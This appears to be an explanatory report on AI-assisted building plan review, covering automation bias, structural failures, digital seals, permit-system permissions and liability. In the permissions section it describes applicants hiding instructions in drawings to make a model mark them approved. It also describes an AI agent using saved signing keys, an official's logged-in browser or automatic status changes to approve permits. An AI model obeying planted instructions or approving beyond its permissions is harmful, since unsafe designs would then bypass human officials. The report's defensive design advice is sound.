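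Experience made some difference in that trial too. The least experienced radiologists followed wrong advice in 41.7% of AI-first cases and the most experienced in 30.0%. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study with nine readers, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans with false AI findings as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both with and without the AI.

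People sometimes accept an obvious error just because it comes from AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with each answer already marked right or wrong and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. They attributed the grade at random to a colleague or to an algorithm. When the work deserved 8, the grades of teachers who thought the suggestion came from an algorithm were 22% further from the fair grade than those of teachers who thought it came from a colleague, after statistical adjustment. The raw difference was smaller, with average errors of 1.59 and 1.39 points. When the work deserved 2, the label made no significant difference.

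Other studies report much lower rates of automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. They changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task, and found rates of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other.

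These percentages aren't directly comparable with Pesapane's, because the 560 tissue assessments include many where the AI was right, while Pesapane's team counted only cases where it was wrong. The identification task also tested only commission errors, so it couldn't measure how often people miss what the software misses.

How well reviewers catch errors also depends on who they are and what task they are given. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers who had little reason to check carefully, while all four of the others gave experts a task that suited their work. But experts doing familiar work can still show automation bias, as they did in the mammography trials, where the task was close to their normal job.

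### How far the findings apply to engineers

Very little of this research involves engineers. No published experiment appears to have measured how many errors planted in AI-checked building plans a licensed engineer or plan reviewer catches.

The closest study is probably *Adopting "blackbox" engineering advice* (Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert, 2025), in which 90 people, 82 of them students, chose the better of two jet engine brackets. Participants saw each bracket's weight and how far it bent under load, and in a second experiment they also had to consider manufacturing time. A simulated AI recommended one bracket each time. Where there was a right answer, the AI gave it in 71% of cases.

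These participants trusted the AI too little. They typically followed 57% of its suggestions in the first experiment and 62% in the second. They picked the better bracket about 76% of the time, slightly more often than someone who always followed the AI would have, but they also rejected a lot of good advice. But when two brackets were about equally good, participants in the first experiment followed the AI's arbitrary choice 78% of the time, although this didn't happen in the second.

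In the City of Seattle's test of CivCheck, plan reviewers finished their own reviews first, so the test couldn't show how many violations they would have missed if they had started from the software's report. The inspection data on solar permits don't help much either, because most of the inspection failures came from poor installation.

Engineers have a large advantage over radiologists because they can often calculate the right answer, for example by recalculating a beam. A radiologist has no formula for deciding whether a shadow is cancer. Engineers also usually have hours or days for a review, whereas the readers in the eye-tracking study took about half a minute per case. So the detection rates from mammography probably underestimate how often engineers catch errors in beam calculations they actually repeat.

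Reviewers may miss more errors when work is difficult to verify. *Cognitive reshaping* notes that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people who corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A plan reviewer looking for a missing fire door across 60 drawings is in much the same position as someone reading mammograms. In NSPE's Case 24-2, Engineer A overlooked missing safety features after only a cursory review.

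Stein (2026) makes a similar argument about nuclear regulators in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, warning that review gradually changes when reviewers routinely see AI output before forming their own judgement, and that they may find this hard to notice. The argument relies on research from other fields, but there is no obvious reason why it would not apply to nuclear reviewers.

Licensing laws are based on the assumption that engineers who could lose their licence will check more carefully. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers used a simulator to test whether accountability had a similar effect on airline pilots. Telling pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Losing a licence is a much bigger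 threat than anything an experimenter can impose, so licensing may still work better than accountability did in the experiment.

### Two structures that failed after computer analysis

In January 1978, the roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut collapsed under snow at about 4:15 in the morning, six hours after five thousand people had watched a basketball game there. The roof was a steel space frame, a three-dimensional grid of bars, measuring 90 by 110 metres. According to UNC Charlotte, the total load that day was less than the engineers had designed for.

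The engineers had relied on an extensive computer analysis. According to ASCE (2020), the analysis used a simplified model of the complex frame that did not reveal weaknesses in some areas. Investigators later found bars in the top layer that were overloaded by more than 800%. A bar in compression can bow sideways and buckle long before the steel crushes. Penn State's *Hartford Civic Center* describes bars along the roof's edges that had nothing to stop them from bending out of the plane of the roof.

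An engineer could have checked those bars by hand. A slender bar with pinned ends buckles at a load of π²EI/L², where E is the stiffness of the steel, I depends on the shape of the bar's cross-section and L is the length between braces. Suppose a calculation includes a brace at the middle of a bar, but the actual joint can't hold the bar in place. L is then twice the assumed length, so the bar buckles at a quarter of the expected load. To catch this error, the engineer would have to look at how the bars connect instead of copying L from the computer model.

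Measurements during construction provided an even simpler check, showing that the roof sagged twice as much as the computer had predicted. Martin and Delatte write in *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* that the engineers ignored this warning, and blame overconfidence in the computer's results. Engineers Ireland's *Hartford stadium collapse* adds that some brackets no longer lined up with the distorted frame, so the contractor cut and extended them to fit. When the city raised concerns about the roof, the designers defended their design. Other people had found the error's effects but couldn't get the designers to investigate.

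In August 1991, the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform sank in a Norwegian fjord. That October, the state oil company, Statoil, blamed design errors, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991). A wall had failed in one of the tricells, the small triangular spaces between the base's 24 large concrete cells.

The designers had used finite element analysis, in which a computer divides a structure into many small pieces and calculates the forces in each. SINTEF, the Norwegian research organization that investigated, found that it underestimated the shear in the wall by 47%. Shear is the force that tends to slice through a wall near its supports. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* explains that the wall had no stirrups, the steel bars that resist shear, because the calculated force was so low. Ivar (1997)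 also blames the arrangement of the other reinforcement. If some of those bars had been about half a metre longer, the tricell could have withstood roughly another 20 metres of water.

*NBC Number 06* (2016), published by NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, shows that an engineer can find the exact shear in a wall supported at both ends using only symmetry and the balance of forces. Suppose such a wall is 4 metres wide and holds back 65 metres of seawater, which presses on it with about 650 kilonewtons per square metre. A strip 1 metre high carries 4 × 650, or 2,600 kilonewtons, and each end supports half of that, or 1,300. If a computer report gave 690, the engineer could see that it was 47% too low without understanding how the program had divided up the wall.

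Computer analysis could also have given the right answer. A more careful analysis after the accident predicted that the wall would fail at a depth of 62 metres, and it had failed at 65. The builder then tested eight full-scale sections, which confirmed the cause, according to Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018). Such tests are expensive, but an engineer could have done the hand calculation in a few minutes.

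### How many errors get through

A simple formula combines the quality of a tool with the quality of its review:

remaining errors = N × p × (1 − d)

N is the number of designs, p is the share the tool gets wrong, and d is the share of those that reviewers catch and correct. The numbers in this table are illustrative and don't come from any real tool or department.

| Designs | Tool error rate (p) | Detection rate (d) | Wrong designs | Caught | Remaining |
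|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 20% | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 3% | 20% | 30 | 6 | 24 |

Suppose a department starts with the tool in the first row, and its vendor then cuts the error rate to 1%. Reviewers now rarely see a mistake, so they check less carefully and catch only a fifth of the errors. The public is still safer, because eight wrong designs get past review instead of 20. Even if the reviewers caught nothing, only 10 would get through.

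A smaller improvement in the tool could let more wrong designs through than at the start. If the error rate falls only to 3% but the reviewers relax just as much and catch only 20% of errors, 24 wrong designs get through. At that detection rate, the tool's error rate has to be below 2.5% for the department to do better than it did at the start.

The formula also counts every error equally. A better tool may remove the common small mistakes and leave the rare serious ones, such as a missing brace. Eight undersized footings would be far worse than 20 mislabelled windows, so a department should estimate p and d separately for errors that could hurt someone.

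Nobody seems to have measured how much worse reviewers get at catching errors as engineering software improves, though some decline is plausible because they get less practice at finding mistakes.

### When the tool is better than its checker

Reviewers can also reject correct work. In the second row of the table, reviewers catch two of the 10 wrong designs. If they also objected to 1% of the 990 correct ones, they would raise about 10 mistaken objections and two valid ones. Most mistaken objections would just waste time, but some could lead the designer to replace a sound beam with a worse one.

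In theoretical physics, human reviewers have already mistaken correct AI answers for errors. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, got 49 right. The researchers initially thought it had failed several more, but when they rechecked those answers with the experts who had written the problems, they found that Astra was correct and the experts' own solutions contained subtle errors.

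*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale. It audited 98 questions from an expert-written test on which a model's answers had been marked wrong. The cause was an error in the test itself for 86 questions, a grading error for four, and the model's own mistake for eight.

An engineer who disagrees with a strong tool should therefore investigate both answers, rather than automatically overrule the tool or give in because it is usually right. The physicists did this by going back through the calculation, and an engineer can go back to the drawings and loads.

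A weaker checker can catch some of a stronger tool's errors. In one of the physics problems, Claude Opus 5.5 used starting data from a published paper instead of the data specified in the question. Somebody who couldn't solve the problem could have spotted this by comparing the two sets of numbers. Similarly, a junior engineer can notice that a sophisticated program has designed the workshop's storage floor for office loads.

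The comparison with physics is limited because each of those problems came with all or most of the information needed to solve it. Building plans often leave things out, and the soil may not match the survey. Astra's only failure was on a problem that was worded slightly imprecisely and required some bending of the rules. A human reviewer who has visited the site may know something that the best available model was never given.

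### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by automation. Others let an official override the software, and the strictest require the official's involvement to be "meaningful".

Green argues that none of these approaches works reliably. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click a button. Officials who are allowed to override software often do it badly. For example, American judges have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention. Policies that require meaningful oversight don't define it, and explaining an algorithm's advice to people can make them trust it more even when it is wrong.

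The policies may also do harm by giving governments "a false sense of security". An agency can buy a poor tool, assure the public that a person makes the final decision, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. A building department could do this with plan review software if it never tested whether its reviewers catch the software's errors.

Green would require an agency to justify a tool in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could use the tool only after winning approval through a democratic process. If officials trust an algorithm so little that they expect to override it often, Green thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it.

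Most of Green's evidence comes from predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Human review has a better chance in engineering than in a courtroom because an engineer can often calculate the right answer, which a judge can't look up. Skitka's students also did better overall with an unreliable aid than without one, so imperfect oversight of a useful tool can still be better than having no tool.

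Green's main demand holds despite these objections. A city that says its reviewers make the software safe should have some evidence of how many errors they catch. Few if any building departments seem to have published such a figure.

### Ways to improve review

Of the ways to review a tool's work in engineering, independent calculation has the strongest case. As with the beam check, the engineer has to start from the original documents. It also helps to use a different method from the tool's, as a hand check of the Sleipner wall would have done. The engineer should write down the answer before opening the tool's report. The radiologists in Pesapane's study often abandoned a correct first reading, but a written calculation should be harder to abandon than an impression because the engineer has to find a mistake in it first.

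Asking an AI to check its own work is a poor substitute for human review. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) reports consistently negative findings on language models' ability to correct themselves, and proposes using a separate program to verify their structural designs.

A building department can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known violations in copies of real plans. If it plants 50 and the reviewers find 30, their estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Planted errors also keep reviewers used to finding something. They have to resemble the tool's real mistakes, including missing items, or the estimate will be too high. The department must also make sure that no altered plan reaches a builder. Airports test their baggage screeners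 in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans, but there is little sign that building departments have tried it.

Reviewers also need enough time. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects* argues that human oversight fails when rules require it without specifying how much. If a careful review takes 45 minutes, a reviewer with 12 plans a day needs nine hours for reviews alone. Setting a minimum time per plan would reveal that shortage, but it wouldn't guarantee careful work, since a reviewer could spend the 45 minutes reading only the software's flags. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make experts follow wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

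Adding a second reviewer didn't reduce errors in another of Skitka's experiments, in which 144 students used the flight simulator alone or in pairs. The pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as the students working alone. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions didn't help either, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Students trained about both kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

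The pairs in that experiment shared a screen and saw the same advice. A second reviewer who saw neither the tool's advice nor the first reviewer's comments would avoid this shared influence, and a building department could run spot checks on CivCheck this way. Even a human colleague's opinion can mislead. The Greek teachers' grades stayed well away from the fair grade when they thought a wrong suggestion came from a colleague.

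Two separate reviews also let a department estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose each reviewer finds 30 errors in the same set of plans, and 18 of them are found by both. If the reviewers work independently and all the errors are equally easy to find, the estimated total is 30 × 30 ÷ 18, or 50. Together they have found 42, so about eight remain. In practice, some errors are hard for anyone to find, so more than eight probably remain.

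Reviewers also need to keep their skills. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *Engineering judgement in the age of AI* argues that an engineer who has never checked a retaining wall by hand will struggle to find a subtle error in an AI's design. A firm or department could have junior staff review some plans without software and compare their findings with the tool's. The staff would practice finding what a report leaves out, and the comparison would sometimes reveal errors in the tool.

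## Digital seals and system permissions that stop software from approving

Careful review is little use if someone can get a permit without it. The workshop's engineer seals a PDF, and the building official approves it by clicking a button. Any program that can copy an image can copy the seal, and one with the official's login can click the button. Digital signatures make the seal much harder to fake, and account permissions can stop software from approving the PDF.

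### How a digital signature works

The engineer starts with two very large, mathematically linked numbers called keys. The engineer keeps the private key secret and can share the public key with anyone.

When the engineer signs the workshop's drawings, the signing software first runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code called a hash. One common function, SHA-256, has about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ possible results, so two different files practically never share a hash by accident. If someone changes the storage floor's live load from 125 to 50 pounds per square foot, the new file has a completely different hash.

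The software then uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. *Digital Signatures*, a web page of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the US government, lists RSA as one method. A toy version of RSA uses the number 33, with 7 as the private key and 3 as the public key. If the hash is 4, the software calculates 4⁷, or 16,384, and divides it by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.

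The city checks the signature with the public key. It calculates 16³, or 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. It also hashes the file it received. If that hash is 4 too, the signature is valid. If someone has altered the drawings and the hash is now 5, the check fails. Anyone could guess a private key of 7, but real RSA keys typically use a number more than 600 digits long in place of 33.

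A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since it was signed and that somebody used the matching private key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* also treats it as evidence that the claimed person signed. That depends on the engineer keeping the key private, because a colleague who borrows it can produce an equally valid signature.

The city also needs to know whose key it is. A company called a certification authority checks the engineer's identity and issues a certificate that links the public key to the engineer's name. The certificate may not show that a board has since suspended the engineer, so the city should also check the licence.

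A valid digital signature is not evidence that the engineer reviewed or understood the drawings. An engineer can sign 60 AI-generated sheets without opening them, and the signature will verify just as it would after three days of checking. If the drawings give the wrong floor load, the signature shows only that the load hasn't changed since the engineer signed.

### What engineering boards require

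NCEES's *Model Rules* (2023) require a digital signature to be unique to the engineer, verifiable and under the engineer's sole control, and to become invalid if anyone changes any data in the document. According to NSPE, most states that allow electronic signatures have similar conditions. FBPE's rules include all four conditions and also require a certification authority to confirm the engineer's identity.

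Sole control is the condition that matters most for AI. If an engineer lets an AI agent work on a computer where the signing key is installed and its password is saved, the agent could seal each drawing as it finished. Even if the agent never does this, the engineer has arguably lost sole control. Keeping the key on a separate device that needs a PIN and a touch would keep control with the engineer, as long as the engineer doesn't simply approve whatever the agent has queued.

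Florida lets one digital signature cover a file with many sheets, with the same force as signing each sheet. This is convenient, but it also means one signature can seal sheets the engineer never opened. When several engineers sign the same file, each must describe the parts they take responsibility for.

Florida engineers can also seal electronic documents using hashes and a handwritten signature. The engineer makes a fixed copy of each document, such as a PDF, and calculates its hash. They then list the documents and their hashes in a "signature report", print it, and sign and seal it by hand. A document counts as sealed only if its hash matches the one in the report.

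The federal hash standard that Florida adopted for this method still includes SHA-1, an older function. In 2017, researchers produced two different PDFs with the same SHA-1 hash. Someone who prepares the drawings could make two versions this way, get one signed, and submit the other, so an engineer should choose SHA-256.

The ordinary legal definition of an electronic signature is much looser. In the existing NCEES model law, it can be an electronic sound, symbol or process that a person attaches to a record with the intent to sign it, so a typed name or a click on "I agree" could qualify. That may be enough for a delivery receipt, but a typed name on the workshop's drawings wouldn't show that someone had changed the floor load after it was added.

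States disagree about scanned signatures. *Oregon Administrative Rules* ban scanned or copied seals and signatures from final documents. *Digital Seals*, guidance for Colorado licensees, explains that an image of a handwritten signature is not equivalent to an electronic signature. But Washington's *WAC 196-23* accepts a scanned handwritten signature if the licensee applies it. Anyone with an old drawing signed by the same engineer can copy the signature from it.

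NCEES may weaken its conditions. The agenda for its August 2026 meeting included a motion to delete all four from the model rules, on the grounds that a revised definition in the model law would cover them. The new definition would require a signature to identify and authenticate the signer, but not to be under the signer's sole control. If delegates passed the motion, they would probably vote on the final wording a year later, as NCEES (2025) described for a 2024 motion on engineering technology degrees. States could still keep their own rules. Dropping sole control would be a mistake, because that condition is the clearest reason an engineer can't give the key to an AI agent.

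A digital signature can break without fraud. The Town of Palm Beach's *Digital Signatures* warns that converting a signed plan to another format or saving it under a new name can remove the signature. Plan review software that writes comments into the signed PDF could also invalidate the signature, so the building department should keep the original untouched and let the software work on a copy.

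### Stolen and borrowed seals

Fake seals can also deceive building owners. The Nebraska Board of Engineers and Architects' *Board Sees Increase in Fraudulent Seal Use* describes owners who bought drawings with fake seals through online marketplaces and believed they were complying with state law. In a Maryland case, someone misused three engineers' seals on work sold through a freelance platform, and investigators traced the person to Bangladesh.

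According to the Maryland Board for Professional Engineers' *ATTN*, people often discover that a seal has been misused when an owner, official or inspector contacts the engineer named on it. A permit system could automatically email the engineer, at the address the licensing board holds, whenever someone files drawings under the engineer's licence number.

Maryland's board recommends digital signatures, and NCEES's *2026 POLC Minutes* (2026) mention a new working group on fraudulent seals. The chair of NCEES's licensure committee has suggested a more basic change, replacing the image of a seal with the kind of authentication banks use. Current model rules also let engineers sign in ink, with either a physical or a digital seal. As long as a city accepts scans of ink signatures, a forger can avoid the digital method.

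Better cryptography doesn't stop an engineer from lending out the seal. The Virgin Islands board suspended the licences of an engineer and another person after the engineer let the other use his seal on land surveys the engineer hadn't prepared, supervised or reviewed, according to VI Consortium's *Virgin Islands Engineering Board Suspends Licenses*. If the engineer had lent a private key and its password instead, every survey would have carried a valid digital signature.

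Engineers therefore have a duty to protect their seals. In Colorado, an engineer whose seal someone else has used illegally must show the board that they had kept control of it, according to *Digital Seals II*. That would be difficult for an engineer who had saved the seal on a shared office computer. In *Engineering Forgeries*, Gonzalez (2026), who chairs Florida's engineering board, advises the state's engineers to use password-protected signatures and to search online for projects that carry their name without permission. Gonzalez adds that engineers who had no part in the misuse typically aren't responsible for the engineering work itself.

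### A permit system that only an official can approve

Boards have written detailed rules for the engineer's signature, but there seem to be few comparable rules for the accounts inside a city's permit system. A city could use an arrangement like this one:

| Account | Read plans | Draft comments and recommend | Approve permits and waivers | Change permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool | Yes | Yes | No | No |
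| Plan reviewer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Building official | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| System administrator | No | No | No | Yes, with a second person's consent |
| Auditor | Yes | No | No | No |

The AI tool needs its own account. If it uses a reviewer's login, the city can't tell the tool's comments from the reviewer's, and if it uses the official's login, it can issue permits. The administrator needs a second person's consent to change permissions, since otherwise they could give the AI tool, or themselves, the power to approve.

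The permit system has to enforce these limits. Instructing a language model never to approve a permit is a much weaker safeguard, because the model might misinterpret the instruction. An applicant could also hide instructions in the drawings for the model to mark them as approved. If the AI account has no power to approve, the worst result is a bad recommendation, which the official can still reject.

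Indirect routes to approval are easier to overlook. Many systems carry out the next step automatically when an application's status changes. If the AI tool sets the status to "review complete" and the system then issues the permit, the tool has approved the workshop without using the approve button. Account permissions also can't prevent a deemed approval, because the law grants it when a deadline passes.

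The city might also need to limit what some of its employees can do. Florida's engineering rules bar government employees who aren't engineers from approving, rejecting or changing an engineer's documents unless a professional engineer who supervises them agrees and takes full responsibility. Suppose an AI tool reports that the workshop's beams are too weak, and a technician wants to reject the calculations. Where the rule applies, the permit system could hold the rejection until the supervising engineer confirms it from a separate account.

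#### Signing in again to approve

An official may stay logged in all day, and an AI agent that controls the official's browser can do whatever the official can. The system should therefore require the official to authenticate again for each approval, preferably by touching a security key or using a fingerprint on a separate device, which the agent can't do even if it can fill in the whole form.

The separate device should show what the official is approving, such as "Issue permit for the workshop, plan version 4". Otherwise the official might think they are approving a fence when the agent has opened the workshop application. The confirmation should expire within a minute or two so that nobody can use it later for another application.

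#### Recording the version and the changes

Suppose the reviewer checks version 3 of the workshop's plans and asks for a wider stair. The designer uploads version 4, which widens the stair but also replaces a beam. If the reviewer looks only at the stair, the official may approve a beam that nobody at the city has checked.

Hashes can detect this. The system records the hash of each sheet when the reviewer finishes with it, then compares it with the hash of the same sheet in the new version. The stair and beam sheets no longer match, so the system sends both back for review. NCEES's model rules also require a description and date for every revision to a sealed document. If another engineer was in charge of the revision, that engineer must sign and seal it.

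The approval record should include the official's name, the time, the decision and the hash of the complete plans. It should also identify the AI report the official saw and the version of the software that produced it, so the city can find the affected permits if a rule proves faulty. The official can digitally sign this record, which makes it much harder to attach the approval to different drawings later.

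A separate log should record what happened before the approval, including each comment the AI tool made and whether the reviewer accepted it. When a reviewer overrides the tool, a short reason is useful, such as "the survey isn't required because all work is indoors". The log should also record any violations the reviewer found but the tool missed, and any change to an account's permissions.

The system can make tampering visible by including the previous entry's hash in each new entry. If someone deletes entry 50, the hash stored in entry 51 no longer matches the entry before it. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the city should send the latest hash to an outside organisation each day. Anyone who then rewrites the earlier entries will create a mismatch with the outside copy.

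### Shared logins and bulk signing

Busy offices get around these controls by sharing logins. An official going on holiday may give a deputy their password and security key instead of requesting an account for the deputy. A city may give a software vendor an official's login because that is the quickest way to connect two systems. The log will then contain approvals under the official's name that the official never made.

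Auditors can look for approvals made while the official was on leave, or for one account used in two distant places within a few minutes. They should also look for accounts that belong to people who have left. The simplest test is to log in as the AI tool and try to approve a dummy application. If the system issues a permit, the tool can approve applications even if city policy forbids it.

Bulk signing is harder to judge. An official who approves 40 permits in two minutes may have reviewed them all earlier in the week, since three seconds each is too little time to read the plans while signing. Auditors therefore need to know when the official opened the plans as well as when the official signed the permits. An official who never opened the plans has done much the same as a Florida provider who signs affidavits for unread files.

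A low number of overrides can be another warning. Suppose earlier tests suggest that the AI tool makes a wrong recommendation in 2% of cases and that reviewers catch 60% of those. In 500 cases, a reviewer should override the tool about six times. If the cases are independent, the chance of no overrides is 0.988⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. A reviewer with none may be accepting recommendations without checking them, though the vendor may have improved the tool since the tests.

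Reviewers who know that auditors count overrides can reject a few harmless comments to raise their count, and anyone can leave a drawing open without reading it. The log can help auditors choose which permits to examine, but somebody has to check the workshop's beams again to find out whether they were properly reviewed.

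## Who is held responsible when approved work fails

The permit log can show who approved the workshop, but not who has to pay if its floor collapses. Suppose an AI design tool misclassified the storage floor as office space and made it much too weak. The engineer sealed the drawings after a quick look, a plan examiner passed them, and the building official issued the permit. Two years later, the owner stacked boxes of tiles upstairs, and the floor collapsed onto a delivery driver.

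The licensing board can discipline the engineer. The driver and the owner can sue for damages, but some of those who contributed to the mistake are much harder to sue than others.

### How the Hyatt Regency's engineers lost their licences

On July 17, 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. One walkway hung directly above the other. In the original design, six continuous steel rods ran from the roof through both walkways, and each walkway rested on its own nuts on the rods. The steel fabricator had trouble making this design and proposed two sets of rods instead, so that the lower walkway hung from the upper one.

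Suppose each walkway puts a load W on each of its connections. An upper connection carries W with continuous rods, but 2W with the fabricator's version. Similarly, if two people are hanging from a rope and the lower one holds the upper one's ankles instead of the rope, the rope carries the same weight, but the upper person's grip has to support both people.

The connections broke the city's code even before the change. *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues, 1982), written for the National Bureau of Standards, estimated that the original arrangement had about 60% of the strength expected under the code. That would have been enough to hold the crowd that evening, but after the change the walkways collapsed under 31% of the load that a connection built to the code should have withstood.

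Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, approved the change without doing the calculations needed to know whether it was safe. When a technician at the firm asked about it, Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". Jack Gillum, the firm's president, had sealed the structural drawings without making sure that anyone had reviewed the one showing the connections. When the atrium roof later collapsed during construction, the owner paid the firm to recheck the whole atrium. The firm reported that the walkways were satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof steel.

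Missouri's licensing board revoked both engineers' licences and the firm's certificate. In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld all three revocations but struck out one finding against Gillum because the board had never charged him with it.

The Hyatt Regency engineers argued that they had expected the fabricator to design the connections, as was customary. But their drawings looked finished, so the fabricator assumed the engineers had designed them. Rechtien (2014) points out in *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* that neither had. An engineer using AI could easily repeat this mistake by assuming the tool had checked a connection when it had only accepted what was on the drawing.

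The court held that custom could not override the licensing statute. By sealing the plans without a written disclaimer, Gillum had taken responsibility for the whole engineering project, including decisions made by the fabricator's unlicensed staff. A court that followed this reasoning would probably still hold the workshop's engineer responsible, even though software had chosen the load.

### Claims against the engineer and the firm

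Missouri's board had to show gross negligence, which the court accepted as meaning "conscious indifference to a professional duty". This is more serious than an ordinary mistake, but the board didn't have to prove that it hurt anyone. The court said the board could have disciplined the engineers once their defective design went into the building, even if the walkways had never fallen. A board could therefore act against the workshop's engineer if somebody noticed the wrong floor load before the collapse.

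The Florida Board of Professional Engineers can discipline an engineer for ordinary negligence. Its *Final Order George Freijo, PE* (2026) concerned materially deficient fire alarm drawings for a condominium in Surfside. The board fined the engineer $1,000, charged him $1,557.95 in costs, and barred him from fire protection work until he passed an examination in it. The restriction protects the public more than the fine does, because it stops him from sealing similar drawings in the meantime.

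Disciplining an engineer does not compensate the injured driver, and a board has little power over unlicensed people. ENR's *Florida Board* describes a man who, according to the board, forged his engineer father's signature hundreds of times. The state may never collect most of the $3.6 million in potential fines. The board referred the case to law enforcement, hoping someone would pursue it.

To win damages for negligence, the driver has to prove that the engineer took less care than a competent engineer would, and that this caused the injury. The Hyatt engineers raised causation in their disciplinary case, pointing out that the rods they had wrongly specified hadn't broken. The court rejected the argument because discipline doesn't depend on causation, but a similar argument could succeed in a civil lawsuit.

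The law doesn't require a perfect design, as NSPE reminds its members. The workshop is an easy case because a competent engineer would have noticed the word "storage" on the drawing. If the engineer had instead spent three days on the review and missed a subtle error that most engineers would also have missed, the engineer might owe the driver nothing. If better AI leaves mostly subtle errors, more victims could have no claim against the engineer who approved the work.

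Some plaintiffs cite the Hyatt ruling to argue that a seal by itself makes an engineer liable in a civil suit, according to *Section 13 Alternate Theories of Liability*. This argument goes well beyond the ruling, because the court stressed that it was not deciding a negligence claim.

The driver would normally sue the engineering firm as well, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence. The owner can also sue the firm for breach of contract. Many design contracts cap the firm's liability to its client, sometimes at the amount of its fee, but the cap generally doesn't apply to people who didn't sign the contract, such as the driver. If the firm promised an error-free design, the owner can prove the claim more easily but will find it harder to collect damages, because professional liability insurance doesn't cover such promises.

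### Claims against the software vendor

The engineering firm's claim against the vendor depends heavily on the software licence. In 2000 the Washington Supreme Court considered a claim by the contractor M.A. Mortenson that a bug in bidding software had made its bid for a Seattle medical centre $1.95 million too low. The vendor had known about the bug, but the court enforced a licence term that limited the contractor's recovery to what it had paid for the software. An engineering firm that accepted similar terms could recover little more than its subscription fees.

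The driver didn't accept the licence, so a product liability claim might work better. In most American states, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. But courts have often treated software as information or a service instead of a product. That may be changing, since in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot's design to go ahead. The vendor would still argue that it sold a tool to a professional who was supposed to check the result.

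The vendor could find industry support for that argument. The ACEC Research Institute's interviewees, who included technology vendors, strongly agreed that engineers remain responsible for their work however they use AI, according to HPAC Engineering's *ACEC Research* (2026). Their view is consistent with licensing law but also convenient for vendors. An engineer's duty to check the floor load shouldn't automatically excuse the company whose tool misread it.

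The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will make software vendors more liable. It treats software as a product, applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and doesn't let vendors avoid liability by contract. If the workshop were in the EU and the software new enough, the driver could claim for the injury, but the owner couldn't claim for the building, because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes.

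### Claims against the reviewer and the city

The plan examiner and the building official also missed the wrong load, but they and the city may owe nothing. Many states protect public bodies from claims over permits and inspections. California, for example, generally shields cities from claims over negligent inspections of property they don't own and over permits they had discretion to grant or refuse. Florida's Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that the City of Hialeah was not liable to condominium owners who blamed its inspectors for defects in their building.

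Without immunity, a city that collects a small fee for each permit would have to guarantee every building, which it could not afford. The threat of lawsuits might also make officials refuse anything unusual. But immunity also lets a city buy plan review software, cut the time its examiners spend on each plan and pay nothing when a weak floor passes review.

Cities are not always immune from liability for defective building work. In 1984 Canada's Supreme Court held the City of Kamloops 25% responsible for a house with defective foundations, because the city had known about the problem and failed to enforce its own stop-work order. California's permit immunity applies only to discretionary decisions. Automatic solar permits involve almost no discretion, so a Californian city might be more exposed to liability for a permit issued by SolarAPP+ than for one that required an official's judgement.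 An injured person would still have to show that the city broke a duty meant to prevent that kind of injury.

In Florida, a private provider who reviews plans lacks the immunity that covers public review and must carry insurance, so an injured person may have a better claim after a private review than after a public one.

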